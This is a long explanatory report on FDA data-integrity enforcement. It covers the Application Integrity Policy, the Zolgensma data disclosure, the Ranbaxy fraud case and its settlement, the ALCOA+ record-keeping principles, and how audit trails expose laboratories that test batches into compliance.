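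The FDA publishes the names of companies under the AIP in its *Application Integrity Policy List*. As of August 2026, the list had eleven names, with four under the drug center, one under the biologics center and six under the device center. The FDA marks five of the eleven as out of business. The list still includes Superpharm, one of the companies in the 1989 scandal, and a Ranbaxy plant in India that the agency added in February 2009.

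The published history of the list starts in 2003. Since then the FDA has added only five companies, most recently Hill Dermaceuticals in October 2011, and removed eight. The history shows both the addition and removal of four companies. Their time on the list ranged from about 18 months to just over ten years, the longest being Hill's.

Swit (2017), a lawyer who helped Par Pharmaceutical recover from the 1989 scandal, estimated in *The Application Integrity Program (AIP)* that only a handful of companies had survived being on the list. Most of the survivors were on it for at least four years. He noted that the AIP usually coincides with prosecutions and lawsuits from competitors or shareholders, so it's hard to know how much of the damage comes from the suspension itself.

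The list does not include a reason why there were no additions after 2011. One partial explanation is that the FDA has a less visible alternative. Gibbs (2005), in *What You Don't Know about AIP Can Hurt You*, reported that the agency could place an "integrity hold" on one or more applications without invoking the AIP against the whole company. The FDA did not publish a list of these holds, and its device center reportedly used them often. If the practice continued, the public list understates how often the FDA suspends review over doubtful data.

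Another possible reason is that contractors now produce much of the evidence. When a laboratory has supplied false data to many applicants, suspending one of them does little about the laboratory, and the FDA can reject its data directly. In June 2026, for instance, the agency sent letters to three device-testing firms about copied, falsified or otherwise invalid data, according to Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026). The AIP also takes a lot of work, since the FDA has to assess applications, review audits and reinspect the company. These explanations are plausible, but none accounts for the whole gap. A lack of suitable cases is unlikely to be the reason, because the FDA continues to find false data.

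### Objections to the policy

Gibbs, a lawyer for device companies, objected mainly that the FDA could suspend a company without a hearing. The agency generally gave no advance notice, and it would not hold a meeting afterward to let the company challenge the decision. He also questioned whether the policy was legal. The law lets the FDA reject an application with false data, but it does not expressly let the agency stop reviewing a different application that meets all the requirements. No company had tested this in court when he wrote.

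The FDA had heard similar objections before it adopted the policy. In 1991, one commenter called deferral a form of debarment, which the agency had no power to impose at the time. The FDA replied that checking data before reviewing them was neither a sanction nor a final decision, and that companies would keep their usual right to contest a refusal or withdrawal. It also said it ordinarily intended to notify companies of wrongdoing and, in some cases, of suspected wrongdoing.

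The FDA's distinction makes sense legally, but it does little to help a company that cannot get a product reviewed for years. Gibbs proposed giving companies a chance to respond before the AIP takes effect, and argued that a week's delay would not hurt the public. This request is fairly modest, since inspectors have usually visited the company by then, so notice would seldom spoil a surprise inspection, and the FDA can withhold approval in the meantime.

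Gibbs's proposal to lift the AIP as soon as an outside auditor is satisfied is riskier. He argued that waiting for an FDA inspection could add months without any benefit, but in the generic drug scandal, a consultant's faulty audits of American Therapeutics came to light only because the FDA checked them.

Others thought the policy was too lenient. One commenter in 1991 wanted the FDA to bar repeat offenders from getting any application approved, and another complained that words such as "ordinarily" and "generally" left the agency too much room to avoid acting. The FDA defended the flexibility as necessary for important drugs. The long gap in the list lends some support to the second complaint, although the FDA may have used unpublished holds instead of the AIP.

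Another objection was that the policy could discourage companies from reporting fraud they discover. If a company thinks the FDA is unlikely to find the fraud, it may avoid a suspension by staying silent. The FDA agreed that this was important but left it to its wider policy on penalties. Gibbs thought a company that reported and corrected its own misconduct might be able to escape the AIP, but the policy does not promise this.

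### The manipulated data behind Zolgensma

This question of disclosure came up again in 2019 with the gene therapy Zolgensma. It treats spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement and often kills infants. Its maker, AveXis, had belonged to the Swiss drug company Novartis since May 2018. The FDA approved Zolgensma on May 24, 2019, when it was the world's most expensive drug at $2.1 million. On June 28, AveXis told the agency that the application contained manipulated data.

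The data came from a test of the product's strength in mice bred to have a version of the disease. Without treatment, these mice die about 15 days after birth. AveXis staff recorded each death on a cage card, copied the date onto a data sheet and calculated how long the treated mice typically survived. They compared the result with survival in mice given a reference batch, so a false date of death could make a batch look stronger or weaker than it was.

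Most of the discrepancies were of only one day, which the company attributed to confusion over whether to count the day of birth. Four were of between two and 19 days and might have made one batch appear more potent, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Decides Against Zolgensma Data Integrity Penalties As Novartis Bureaucratizes AveXis*. AveXis had stopped using the test to release batches in June 2018, but the results mattered to the application because they helped show that the early-trial product was comparable to the version in later trials.

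In its reply to the FDA's inspectors, AveXis (2019) wrote that on March 14 an employee had accused two senior executives of altering mouse data or telling others to do so. Both denied it. The company hired outside lawyers and kept the investigation secret from the executives so they could not interfere with the evidence. It put them on leave on May 3 after finding that they had no credible explanation for the discrepancies, and opened a formal quality investigation on May 8. The FDA approved the company's product 16 days later, when AveXis still had not told the agency about the accusation.

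AveXis said the investigation was complex and that it had followed standard industry practice by finishing its preliminary work before reporting. This reasonably explains some delay, since accusations need to be checked. It is less convincing for the three weeks before approval, when the company already considered the accusations credible enough to remove two executives from their posts.

In August 2019, FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy* confirmed that the company knew about the manipulation before approval and did not disclose it. The agency said the problem affected a small portion of the product testing data and did not change its positive assessment of the human trials. It left Zolgensma on the market and warned that it might seek civil or criminal penalties.

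In an internal memo, Wilson Bryan, who led the FDA office responsible for gene therapies, said he believed the agency would still have approved the product if AveXis had reported the problem sooner, but not by the target date of May 31, according to Mezher (2019), in *FDA Reviewing Data Manipulation in Application for Novartis Gene Therapy Zolgensma*. The delay in reporting brought AveXis an earlier approval, whether or not the company intended it.

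The FDA's statement did not mention the AIP, although the case fit several of the policy's definitions. Employees had allegedly altered data, and the company had not told the FDA about a problem it knew of. But the known manipulation involved a single application, and under its procedures the FDA usually handles such cases through ordinary review. The FDA could have argued that misconduct by senior executives was a company-wide problem, but even then Zolgensma might have qualified for an exception as an important treatment.

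AveXis took some of the steps the AIP would have called for. It fired the two executives, drew up a corrective plan and hired an outside consultant. But RAPS's *Questions Pile Up for Novartis* reports that the FDA's inspectors found no record that the company had audited, or planned to audit, all the other data that might have been affected. Bryan expected AveXis to correct its application through supplements, whereas the AIP ordinarily requires a new application to replace fraudulent data.

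On March 31, 2020, the FDA said it would take no regulatory action in the Zolgensma data manipulation case. It classified the inspection as "voluntary action indicated", the middle of its three outcomes (Brennan, 2020, *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*). Brennan warned that other companies might now expect to escape punishment if they found manipulated data and waited until after approval to disclose them. The FDA's judgment that Zolgensma was safe and effective explains why it stayed on sale, but does not address this concern.

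Novartis voluntarily promised to tell the FDA within five business days of its quality staff receiving any credible allegation about data in a pending application. AveXis had decided by March 28, 2019, that the accusations merited further investigation. Counting from that date, the new deadline would have been April 4, seven weeks before the FDA approved Zolgensma.

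## The Ranbaxy case from internal report to guilty plea

Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest drugmaker and the first foreign company to sell generics in the United States. On May 13, 2013, its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, four of them for lying to the FDA, and the group agreed to pay $500 million. A Ranbaxy executive had found invented data in the company's files almost nine years earlier, and the FDA had known about the allegations for nearly eight years.

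### What the internal review found

In 2004 the World Health Organization (WHO) inspected Vimta Laboratories, a contractor that had tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs in people, and found identical results for different patients. On August 18, Ranbaxy's new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, showed the WHO's letter to Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who managed the company's research information. He asked Thakur to find out how widespread the problem was. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) draws on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, government records and interviews with employees to reconstruct what happened next.

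Thakur gave each of his project managers a region and had them compare Ranbaxy's manufacturing data with what the company had told regulators there. After ten days Kumar had enough for a four-page report to the chief executive, Brian Tempest. Ranbaxy had sold 163 approved products in Brazil since 2000 and had fully and accurately tested eight of them. In other countries, it had submitted data from different products or from tests that nobody had done. For its HIV drugs, it had mixed ingredients that failed purity tests with good ones until the blend passed.

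Some of the methods resembled those of 1989. Company scientists told Thakur's team that managers had directed them to use brand-name drugs in place of Ranbaxy's own in bioequivalence tests. Former employees said the company sometimes tested small research batches, which are easier to control, and described them to the FDA as much larger ones. Kathy Spreen, a physician in the US office, became suspicious when the blood-level curves for two Ranbaxy drugs matched the brands' curves exactly. Even two batches of the same drug differ slightly. She repeatedly asked for the underlying data but never received them.

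Late in 2004 Kumar presented the findings to five board members, including Tempest and the chairman. One slide referred to more than 200 products in more than 40 countries with data "fabricated to support business needs." He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling regulators. He got no support and resigned within two days. On November 9 Ranbaxy withdrew the seven Vimta-tested AIDS drugs from the WHO's list of accepted products but did not disclose the wider problem. Vimta said it had carried out its studies as required and had not known Ranbaxy would send them to the WHO.

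E-mails from 2005 show that managers knew about the missing data by then. One scientist refused to supply data for an application in Spain because the company's archive and its earlier filing did not match at all. The head of stability testing at the Dewas plant wrote, copying Tempest, that he had no data for any of 22 priority products. These e-mails were written after the review, so they do not show whether managers knew before it. One former official says managers ordered the review because they did not know. However, according to *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, a summary by Florence, Luce and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, Ranbaxy later admitted that outside consultants had identified problems with its manufacturing and stability tests as early as 2003.

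Three months after the board presentation, internal auditors began a ten-week examination of Thakur's department. The company then accused him of visiting pornographic websites at work. Thakur says the company's computer staff planted the evidence. He resigned on April 24, 2005.

### The tip to the FDA

On August 15, 2005, Thakur wrote under a false name to regulators in several countries. When nobody answered, he wrote to the FDA's commissioner. Edwin Rivera-Martinez, a compliance official, then arranged a call with him. By October, Rivera-Martinez's division had asked for urgent inspections at Dewas and at a newer plant in Paonta Sahib. It advised inspectors to collect documents on the day they requested them, because Thakur had described overnight forgeries.

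The FDA nevertheless followed its usual practice for foreign plants and told Ranbaxy almost three months ahead that inspectors were coming. In January 2006 Thakur passed on a warning from former colleagues that senior managers were staying at both plants to produce the documents inspectors might request. The inspectors reached Paonta Sahib on February 20. An inspection there in December 2004 had found nothing wrong, but this time the inspectors had inside information and found serious problems with the plant's stability tests.

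### How Ranbaxy falsified its stability tests

In a stability test, a company stores samples in a chamber at a set temperature and humidity, then removes and analyzes some at fixed times, such as after three, six and nine months. The results support the expiry date only if each sample spent the stated time in the stated conditions.

At Paonta Sahib, inspectors found hundreds of samples that staff had taken out of the chambers and put in refrigerators until someone could test them. The logbooks did not identify the samples or show how long they had been there. Ranbaxy counted 239 samples that it was using for US applications. For a later list of 67 samples, it estimated that they had been refrigerated for between two and 201 days but had no records to confirm this. The FDA described these findings in its AIP letter of February 2009.

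Pink Sheet's *Time Waits for No Lab, Ranbaxy Learns* attributes the refrigeration to an overworked laboratory. This is plausible because cold slows decay, so a sample refrigerated after three months at room temperature might still give roughly a three-month result when tested much later. But Ranbaxy had not told the FDA about the refrigerators, and without a log nobody could show when each sample had gone into one.

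A backlog also does not excuse the false test dates. Suppose a laboratory takes out samples at three, six and nine months, refrigerates them and tests them all in the tenth month. If it reports three tests on three different dates, a reviewer will believe the company has been monitoring the drug throughout. If the three-month sample fails, the company finds out seven months late, and patients may have been taking the drug in the meantime.

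Ranbaxy's corrected records showed that tests it had reported as months apart had taken place on the same day or within a few days. The company and a consultant rechecked 171 test reports, and every one needed a corrected date. They also found 122 cases in which reported values did not match the raw data. In 15 approved generic applications, they found 1,676 errors in dates, packaging and results.

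The recheck found that all 129 samples behind those 171 reports had met their specifications. But in another application, Ranbaxy had reported a passing result for an impurity that exceeded its limit. It had also submitted results for samples that did not exist, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*.

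Ranbaxy's corrections were also unreliable. In July 2007 it sent the FDA corrected reports for simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, which stated that some samples had spent up to 116 days in a refrigerator. In November it filed a second set for the same batches that did not mention refrigeration and gave some different dates and results. Three employees had prepared, checked and approved each set. For two other drugs, the company sent the FDA corrected test dates in August 2006, then went back to submitting the false ones.

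In March 2008 inspectors found false records of another kind at Batamandi, a unit of the Paonta Sahib site. They compared production and cleaning records with the guards' gate log. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) describes 21 instances of employees signing for work on days they were absent or after they had left. Ranbaxy replied that the gate log was not meant to be accurate, but in the same paragraph it relied on the log to show that one employee had been there on other days. Ranbaxy also said that a supervisor had asked a colleague to bring the records to him in another building because he believed he could certify the work without seeing it.

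### How a whistleblower sues for the government

In June 2006 the FDA sent Ranbaxy a warning letter about its Paonta Sahib plant and stopped approving new drugs made there. Malvinder Singh, who had become chief executive that January, went to the agency in November to ask it to reconsider. The FDA asked to see audits by the company's consultant, Parexel, but Ranbaxy claimed they were confidential. On February 14, 2007, federal agents searched Ranbaxy's US headquarters. The company said it was not aware of any wrongdoing.

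Thakur had started as an informant with no lawyer. In April 2007 he sued Ranbaxy under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims for public money. The complaint stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join the case. In a successful case, the whistleblower, whom lawyers call the relator, gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government joins and up to 30% if it does not.

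Lying to the FDA is not by itself a claim for money, so Thakur had to connect the false data to public spending. He alleged that Ranbaxy had sold drugs that did not match their specifications or approved formulas, causing Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, to pay false claims. The federal government and several states later joined the suit, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers* (2013).

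It is uncertain whether this argument would have won in court. Most earlier cases of this kind against drug companies were about marketing drugs for unapproved uses, and Florence and colleagues thought there were strong arguments against treating bad manufacturing as a false claim. Ranbaxy settled, so no court ruled on the question in its case.

### The import ban and the AIP letter

On September 16, 2008, the FDA issued an import alert that barred more than 30 generic drugs made at Ranbaxy's Dewas and Paonta Sahib plants. It exempted capsules of the antiviral ganciclovir because Ranbaxy was the only US supplier, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Drugs Manufactured at the Dewas and Paonta Sahib*. The ban did not affect Ranbaxy's other plants, which supplied as many as 59 products (Scrip's *Ranbaxy Disappointed By U.S. FDA’s Warning Letters And “Import Alert”* (2008)).

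The FDA did not recall the two plants' drugs that were already in American pharmacies. Officials told reporters that they had no evidence of harm and that every product they had tested met its specifications, according to the FDA's *Transcript of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs* (2008). One reporter pointed out that side-effect reports would probably not reveal that a pill was too weak. An official agreed that this was hard to detect and said the agency's product tests were important for that reason.

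But in 2006 the FDA had analyzed samples of Ranbaxy's acne drug isotretinoin, sold as Sotret, and found that batches had lost strength before their expiration dates, according to Pink Sheet's *Ranbaxy Stability Testing System Draws FDA GMP Warning Letter* (2006). Ranbaxy blamed the FDA's test method. In 2013 it admitted selling adulterated drugs, including Sotret.

On February 25, 2009, the FDA invoked the AIP for applications that contained data from Paonta Sahib. Its letter cited the refrigerated samples, the false dates and the signatures of absent employees as a pattern of untrue statements. In June 2008, the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo had agreed to buy control of Ranbaxy in a deal worth $4.6 billion. Singh, who had sold his family's shares but stayed on as chief executive, left within three months of the letter.

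Ranbaxy had agreed to retest Sotret, its version of isotretinoin. In October 2008, after the import ban, it bought 12 boxes of a competitor's version without making the reports that US safety rules require, and an executive carried them to India in a suitcase. Eban could not establish how Ranbaxy used such drugs, though some former employees suspected that it tested them in place of its own. The FDA approved the new Sotret data, but within a year the company had to start recalling the drug again because it was degrading too fast.

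### How Ranbaxy kept winning approvals

The FDA restricted particular plants, so Ranbaxy could still get approval for drugs made elsewhere. It received six approvals in the nine months after Thakur first contacted the agency. The 2008 import ban covered about 30 drugs, 11 of which the FDA had approved after his tip.

The most valuable approval was for generic atorvastatin, the cholesterol drug sold under the brand name Lipitor. The first generic company to challenge a brand's patent can win 180 days without competition from other generics, and Ranbaxy held this right for atorvastatin. It had applied to make the drug at an Indian plant that the FDA later restricted. The agency let it move production to a US plant that was not under investigation, and gave final approval in November 2011. Ranbaxy sold $600 million worth of the drug in six months.

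A year later Ranbaxy recalled 41 lots after finding glass particles in some of them. *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* (Eban, 2013) reports that the FDA allowed sales to resume in March 2013, two months before the guilty plea.

An FDA spokesman said the agency had to judge each application by the facility involved, and that the data problems had occurred at other plants. This is a reasonable defense of the atorvastatin approval, but it does not explain why the FDA treated the misconduct as local. The agent handling Thakur's case had told him in 2006 that proving even half his claims would bring down the entire company. The FDA may not have had enough proof of a company-wide cause to extend the AIP to other sites.

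David Nelson, who investigated the case for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, went further, arguing that the FDA's rules required it to make Ranbaxy recall every drug and resubmit every application. But the AIP calls for recalls only where appropriate. The FDA also had a practical reason to avoid a long dispute over atorvastatin, because Ranbaxy's exclusive right could have delayed other companies' copies.

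### The consent decree

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge turns into a court order. The company avoids a trial, and the government can ask the court to punish violations as contempt. A decree therefore gives the FDA much firmer control over a company's return to compliance than the AIP does.

Ranbaxy signed its decree on December 20, 2011, without admitting or denying the allegations, and the Justice Department filed it on January 25, 2012. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) barred the company from making drugs for the US market at Paonta Sahib and Dewas until an independent expert had certified the plants and the FDA had accepted the result. It also extended the review freeze to applications with data from Dewas, which the AIP letter had not covered, but exempted the application for atorvastatin.

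Ranbaxy also had to hire a data integrity expert with no other ties to the company. The expert had to interview current employees, try to find former ones, identify the managers in charge at the time and audit every affected application. The reports went to the FDA and Ranbaxy at the same time, and the expert could meet the FDA without the company present. The audits had a gap, since the expert did not have to visit outside laboratories that had supplied data and needed to check only the records Ranbaxy held.

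If the audit found even one untrue statement of material fact, Ranbaxy generally had to give up the application. Lesser irregularities counted only if they formed a pattern that the FDA thought affected approval. However, Ranbaxy could keep an application from Paonta Sahib if it had replaced all the bad data before the AIP letter. Ranbaxy had four years to finish the audits, after which it would lose any application that the expert had not audited.

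For future applications, the decree required a new Office of Data Reliability in the United States. Its head could block any submission and had to certify that the data were accurate and complete. If this official recommended disciplining an employee or withdrawing an application, the FDA had to be notified within five days, so management could not ignore the advice without the agency knowing. Employees also got an anonymous reporting line.

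Ranbaxy gave up its claims to 180 days of exclusive sales on three pending drugs and stood to lose its claims on five others if it missed certain dates. A new untrue statement could cost it up to $3 million, capped at $30 million a year, according to Fierce Pharma's *Department of Justice files consent decree of permanent injunction against Ranbaxy*. By August 2012 the FDA had withdrawn 27 generic applications at the company's request, according to Gaffney (2012), in *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*.

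### The guilty plea and the settlement

The criminal investigation and Thakur's lawsuit continued after the decree and ended on May 13, 2013, when Ranbaxy USA pleaded guilty to the following charges.

| Felony charge | Counts | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and mislead | 1 | Drugs from the two Indian plants, 2005 and 2006 |
| Failing to file required reports with intent to defraud and mislead | 2 | Missing reports in 2003, 2004 and 2007 |
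| Knowingly making false statements to the FDA | 4 | Annual reports on four antibiotics, filed in 2006 and 2007 |

Some early accounts, including *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges in Largest False Claims Case Ever* (Gaffney, 2013), gave the number of felonies as three, but there were seven counts covering three kinds of charge. The missing reports were field alerts, which a company must send within three working days of learning that a drug it has distributed has deteriorated or failed its specifications.

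The $500 million consisted of a $130 million criminal fine, $20 million in forfeited assets and $350 million for the civil claims. Of the civil money, $231.8 million went to the federal government and $118.2 million to the states. Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21%, of the federal share. Ranbaxy and the government agreed that the company had gained $100 million from its crimes, which put the fine at the low end of the sentencing range. They did not publish an estimate of what public programs had spent on the bad drugs, so the civil payment cannot be compared with the loss.

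The admissions were much narrower than Kumar's presentation to the board. They mainly concerned manufacturing and stability tests at two plants that supplied the United States, and did not cover the invented data in Brazil and elsewhere. The evidence for that wider fraud is the internal report, the e-mails and the former employees' accounts. This evidence is strong, but no court has tested it as part of the plea.

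By the day of the plea, prosecutors had not charged any current or former Ranbaxy executive. The civil consent decree named three executives as defendants, but two of them had taken up their posts after the alleged misconduct. Ranbaxy's chief executive, Arun Sawhney, said the company was "disappointed by the conduct of the past" and stressed that current management had cooperated. In 2008, Singh had blamed a plot by competitors, and in 2013 his spokesman denied any impropriety.

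Florence and colleagues thought the felony pleas made debarment mandatory but found its practical effect unclear. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, which lists the agency's measures with their dates, includes no debarment.

### Why the case took nearly eight years

The FDA could not act on Thakur's word alone. Days after his first call with the agency, it announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy AIDS drug for children. When he protested, Rivera-Martinez told him that the approval came before his tip and that only proof of fraud could reverse it. The proof was in records in India, which Ranbaxy controlled and had months to prepare for inspection.

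The FDA also gave Ranbaxy repeated chances to correct itself. At the 2008 briefing, a reporter asked why the import ban came more than two years after the first warning letter. Deborah Autor, the agency's head of drug compliance, replied that the problems in 2006 had not seemed serious enough for a ban, and that the FDA had then worked with the company to correct them. Officials described the problems as ones with manufacturing processes and emphasized that product samples had passed testing. This approach suits a company that makes honest mistakes, but Thakur had reported deliberate forgery.

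In the spring of 2006 Rivera-Martinez told Thakur that his colleagues were under pressure to approve Ranbaxy's version of the cholesterol drug pravastatin when the brand's patent protection ended that week.

Ranbaxy added to the delay. It withheld the Parexel audits, and in July 2008 prosecutors asked a court to order their release. The FDA sent the company a draft of the consent decree in August 2010 and waited six months for a reply. More than a third of the time between Thakur's tip and the guilty plea passed after the FDA sent that draft. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had acted appropriately on the evidence it had at the time.

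### More plant bans and a new owner

After the plea, the FDA used its power under the decree to ban drugs from two more of Ranbaxy's Indian plants, Mohali in September 2013 and Toansa in January 2014. The decree had been in force for about two years by the second ban.

Sun Pharmaceutical, another Indian company, announced in 2014 that it would buy Ranbaxy, and completed the merger in March 2015. Sun had data problems too. According to RAPS, FDA inspectors at one of its plants in Gujarat found workers running "trial" analyses of samples in November 2013, a practice that can let a laboratory repeat a test without recording the failures. The FDA let the Mohali plant resume operations in 2017, but in May 2023 it sent Sun a letter about noncompliance with the decree there.

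Daiichi Sankyo's strategy chief told Eban in March 2010 that he did not feel fooled, but the company came to believe that the sellers had deceived it. By May 2013 it was claiming fraud, according to a headline on Fortune's *Katherine Eban* page. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal in Singapore ordered Singh and other former shareholders to pay the company damages for concealing information about the US investigations.

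Paonta Sahib was still on the FDA's AIP list in August 2026, more than 17 years after the agency added it. Under the decree, the FDA must lift the policy there once the company has finished the internal review, audits and corrective plan to the agency's satisfaction. The list gives no reason why the policy remains in force. Perhaps little remains to review, since Ranbaxy was due to lose any unaudited applications from the plant in January 2016, in which case the plant's new owner would gain little by completing the process.

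## ALCOA+ and the rules for trustworthy records

Many of Ranbaxy's false records broke ordinary rules of record-keeping. Employees signed for work on days they were absent, nobody logged when samples went into the refrigerators, and two sets of reports on the same batches disagreed. Drug regulators sum up these rules in the acronym ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. A later version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available.

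### The origin of the acronym

Stan Woollen coined the acronym ALCOA at the FDA in the early 1990s as a memory aid. In *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA* (2010), he recalls that his new job involved a lot of public speaking and that he could easily remember the name of a well-known aluminum company. While preparing one talk, he ran out of room on a slide and included only the acronym, and at least one puzzled listener asked him what it stood for.

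Woollen traces the ideas behind the letters to older FDA regulations, above all the good laboratory practice rules of 1978, where a single paragraph covers nearly all five. It requires staff to record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", date each entry on the day they make it, and sign or initial it. Any change must leave the original entry readable.

The history of the "plus" is less clear. Redica, a company that analyzes regulatory data, reports that the list grew with input from the EMA. The FDA's main guidance on the subject, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), uses only the original five terms, but it defines data integrity as completeness, consistency and accuracy, and it cites existing rules on how long companies must keep records. The added terms therefore mostly describe duties that US manufacturers already had.

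The table applies each attribute to an analyst who weighs a sample of crushed tablets and measures how much drug it contains.

| Attribute | Record that meets it | Record that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The analyst logs in under her own name | Four analysts share one login |
| Legible | She crosses out a wrong figure with one line, so it stays readable | She covers the wrong figure with correction fluid |
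| Contemporaneous | She records the weight as soon as the balance settles | She fills in the week's weights on Friday |
| Original | She keeps the balance's own printout | She copies the weight into a notebook and throws the printout away |
| Accurate | She enters 50.3 mg when the balance shows 50.3 mg | She enters 48.9 mg |
| Complete | She keeps every result, including a failure | She keeps only the passes |
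| Consistent | The weighing has an earlier time than the measurement | The measurement has an earlier time than the weighing |
| Enduring | The laboratory backs up the file for as long as the rules require | The only copy is on thermal paper that fades |
| Available | The laboratory opens a three-year-old file when an inspector asks | The file survives, but nobody has software that can read it |

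The false weight in the table, 48.9 mg instead of 50.3 mg, would raise the test result by almost 3%, because the laboratory calculates potency by dividing the amount of drug it finds by the weight of the sample. A batch that measured 94% of its labeled strength would come out at nearly 97%.

### How Able Laboratories passed on paper

According to McDowall's *Able Laboratories Fraud Case* (2025), analysts at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, changed sample weights until the calculation gave a passing result. They also switched vials and pasted in chromatograms, the graphs that show each substance as a peak. Able had passed several pre-approval inspections because FDA inspectors concentrated on paper records, which looked adequate.

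After a whistleblower came forward, four inspectors arrived on May 2, 2005, and examined Able's chromatography software. Its audit trail, the automatic log of changes to records, had been running since installation, and nobody could turn it off. In one test, which required at least 90% of the drug atenolol to dissolve, someone had changed the result from 30.9% to 102.8%. Able lost its product approvals, recalled 3,184 batches and was bankrupt by October.

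The evidence was on Able's computers, but the company's quality staff did not review it. McDowall identifies this as the first case in which the FDA cited a company for failing to review audit trail entries. US manufacturing rules require a second person to review original laboratory records for accuracy and completeness. The rules do not mention audit trails, but since Able the FDA has applied this review requirement to electronic records too.

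### Controls on laboratory computers

Each analyst needs a personal login, because with a shared one, no one can tell who did the work. FDA accepts shared accounts only for viewing data. It also recommends that the system administrator, who can alter files and settings, be independent of the people responsible for the results. An analyst who is also the administrator could change the settings so that deletions aren't recorded, then delete a failed test.

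Analysts should also be unable to change the computer's clock, since every time stamp depends on it. Someone who set the clock back could make today's test look like last month's. McDowall lists "time travel" and analysts' ability to delete and manipulate data among the problems in two warning letters the FDA sent in March and April 2025.

For a chromatography run, FDA expects the audit trail to include the user's name, the date and time, the settings that determined where each peak began and ended, and any reprocessing. The company should also document why it reprocessed the data. The software should save data after every sample injection, because an analyst who can wait until the end of a set to save may discard bad results first.

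Laboratories must also keep metadata, the information needed to understand a number. The FDA's example is the number 23, which means nothing without a unit such as milligrams. Other metadata identify the instrument, the material, the operator and the time of the test. A reviewer can use the metadata to reconstruct how the laboratory got the number.

A printout cannot replace an electronic file that a user can reprocess. An analyst can redraw the baseline under a peak to make the peak larger or smaller, but the printout shows only the version the analyst chose. A printed infrared spectrum may also leave out the part of the range where a contaminant would appear. The printout from a simple balance, however, may be the original record.

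The FDA compares reviewing an audit trail to checking the crossed-out entries on a paper record, and it wants the people who review the rest of the data to review the audit trail at the same time. If the regulations require a review before a batch goes on sale, the reviewer must check the audit trail by then too. If the regulations set no schedule, the company can set its own according to the risk.

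A laboratory with good instrument controls can still produce unreliable results if it does not control its calculations. ECA Academy's *FDA Warning Letter Highlights Deficiencies in SST and HPLC Practices* describes a firm that calculated its results in unvalidated spreadsheets. Staff had deleted several of the files, and there was no audit trail for reconstructing the calculations.

### Binding rules and guidance

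The main US regulation on electronic records is 21 CFR Part 11 (Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations). It sets out when an electronic signature is legally equivalent to a handwritten one. Woollen notes that it also requires computer systems to produce accurate and complete copies of records that people can read and the FDA can inspect. Part 11 applies alongside the manufacturing rules in Part 211, which require laboratories to keep "complete data derived from all tests."

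The FDA's 2018 guidance is not binding, so a company can use another method that satisfies the law. But the guidance explains how the agency interprets binding rules, so a company that ignores it may well break one of them.

According to Unger's *FDA's New Data Integrity Guidance* (2018), the FDA had enforced data integrity since the early 2000s but published guidance later than several other regulators. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance for manufacturers in 2015 and a wider version, covering other kinds of regulated work, in 2018. The WHO published its guidance in 2016 and revised it in 2021. McDowall prefers the 2016 version, which he considers the best explanation of ALCOA+ in any regulator's document. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates coordinate their standards, published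 its guidance for manufacturers and distributors in 2021.

### Six injections and two reported results

Testing into compliance means repeating a test until it passes and reporting only the pass. Suppose a tablet must contain 95.0% to 105.0% of its labeled amount of drug. The laboratory's procedure calls for two injections of the sample, both of which must pass, but the analyst makes six.

| Injection | Result | Paper report | Raw files | Audit trail |
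|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | Absent | In a folder named "Trial" | Run at 9:10 |
| 2 | 93.7% | Absent | In a folder named "Trial" | Run at 9:25 |
| 3 | 94.7% | Absent | Missing | Run at 9:40, deleted at 9:54 |
| 4 | 94.4% | Absent | Missing | Run at 9:55, deleted at 10:09 |
| 5 | 95.3% | Reported | In the batch folder | Run at 10:10 |
| 6 | 95.1% | Reported | In the batch folder | Run at 10:25 |

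The paper report gives an average of 95.2%, and both of its figures match the instrument's measurements. The analyst signed it on the right day, and a colleague checked the arithmetic. A reviewer who saw only the paper would approve the batch.

A reviewer who searched the raw files beyond the batch folder would find two passes and two failures. Only the audit trail shows that there were six injections and that the analyst deleted two. It may not preserve the deleted results, in which case an inspector would know that two were missing but not that they had failed. The average of all six is 94.5%, below the limit.

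Persistence makes this method effective. If the batch is slightly too weak, random variation might still let one injection in five pass, which is roughly what these six results suggest. An honest laboratory that made two injections would then pass both only 4% of the time. An analyst who can make n injections and choose any two passes succeeds with probability

1 − 0.8ⁿ − n × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

This comes to 34% for six injections, 62% for ten and 93% for twenty.

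The analyst should have stopped at 9:25 and reported the two failures for investigation. FDA allows a laboratory to set aside a failing result if it documents a scientifically sound reason, such as a leak in the instrument. Even then, the failing result and the investigation report must stay in the record that the quality unit reviews before deciding on the batch.

Laboratories sometimes disguise extra tests as instrument checks. In a system suitability test, analysts inject a standard solution several times before a run to confirm that the readings are precise. If they inject a sample from the batch instead, they can see whether the batch will pass before the official test begins. The FDA prohibits using samples this way.

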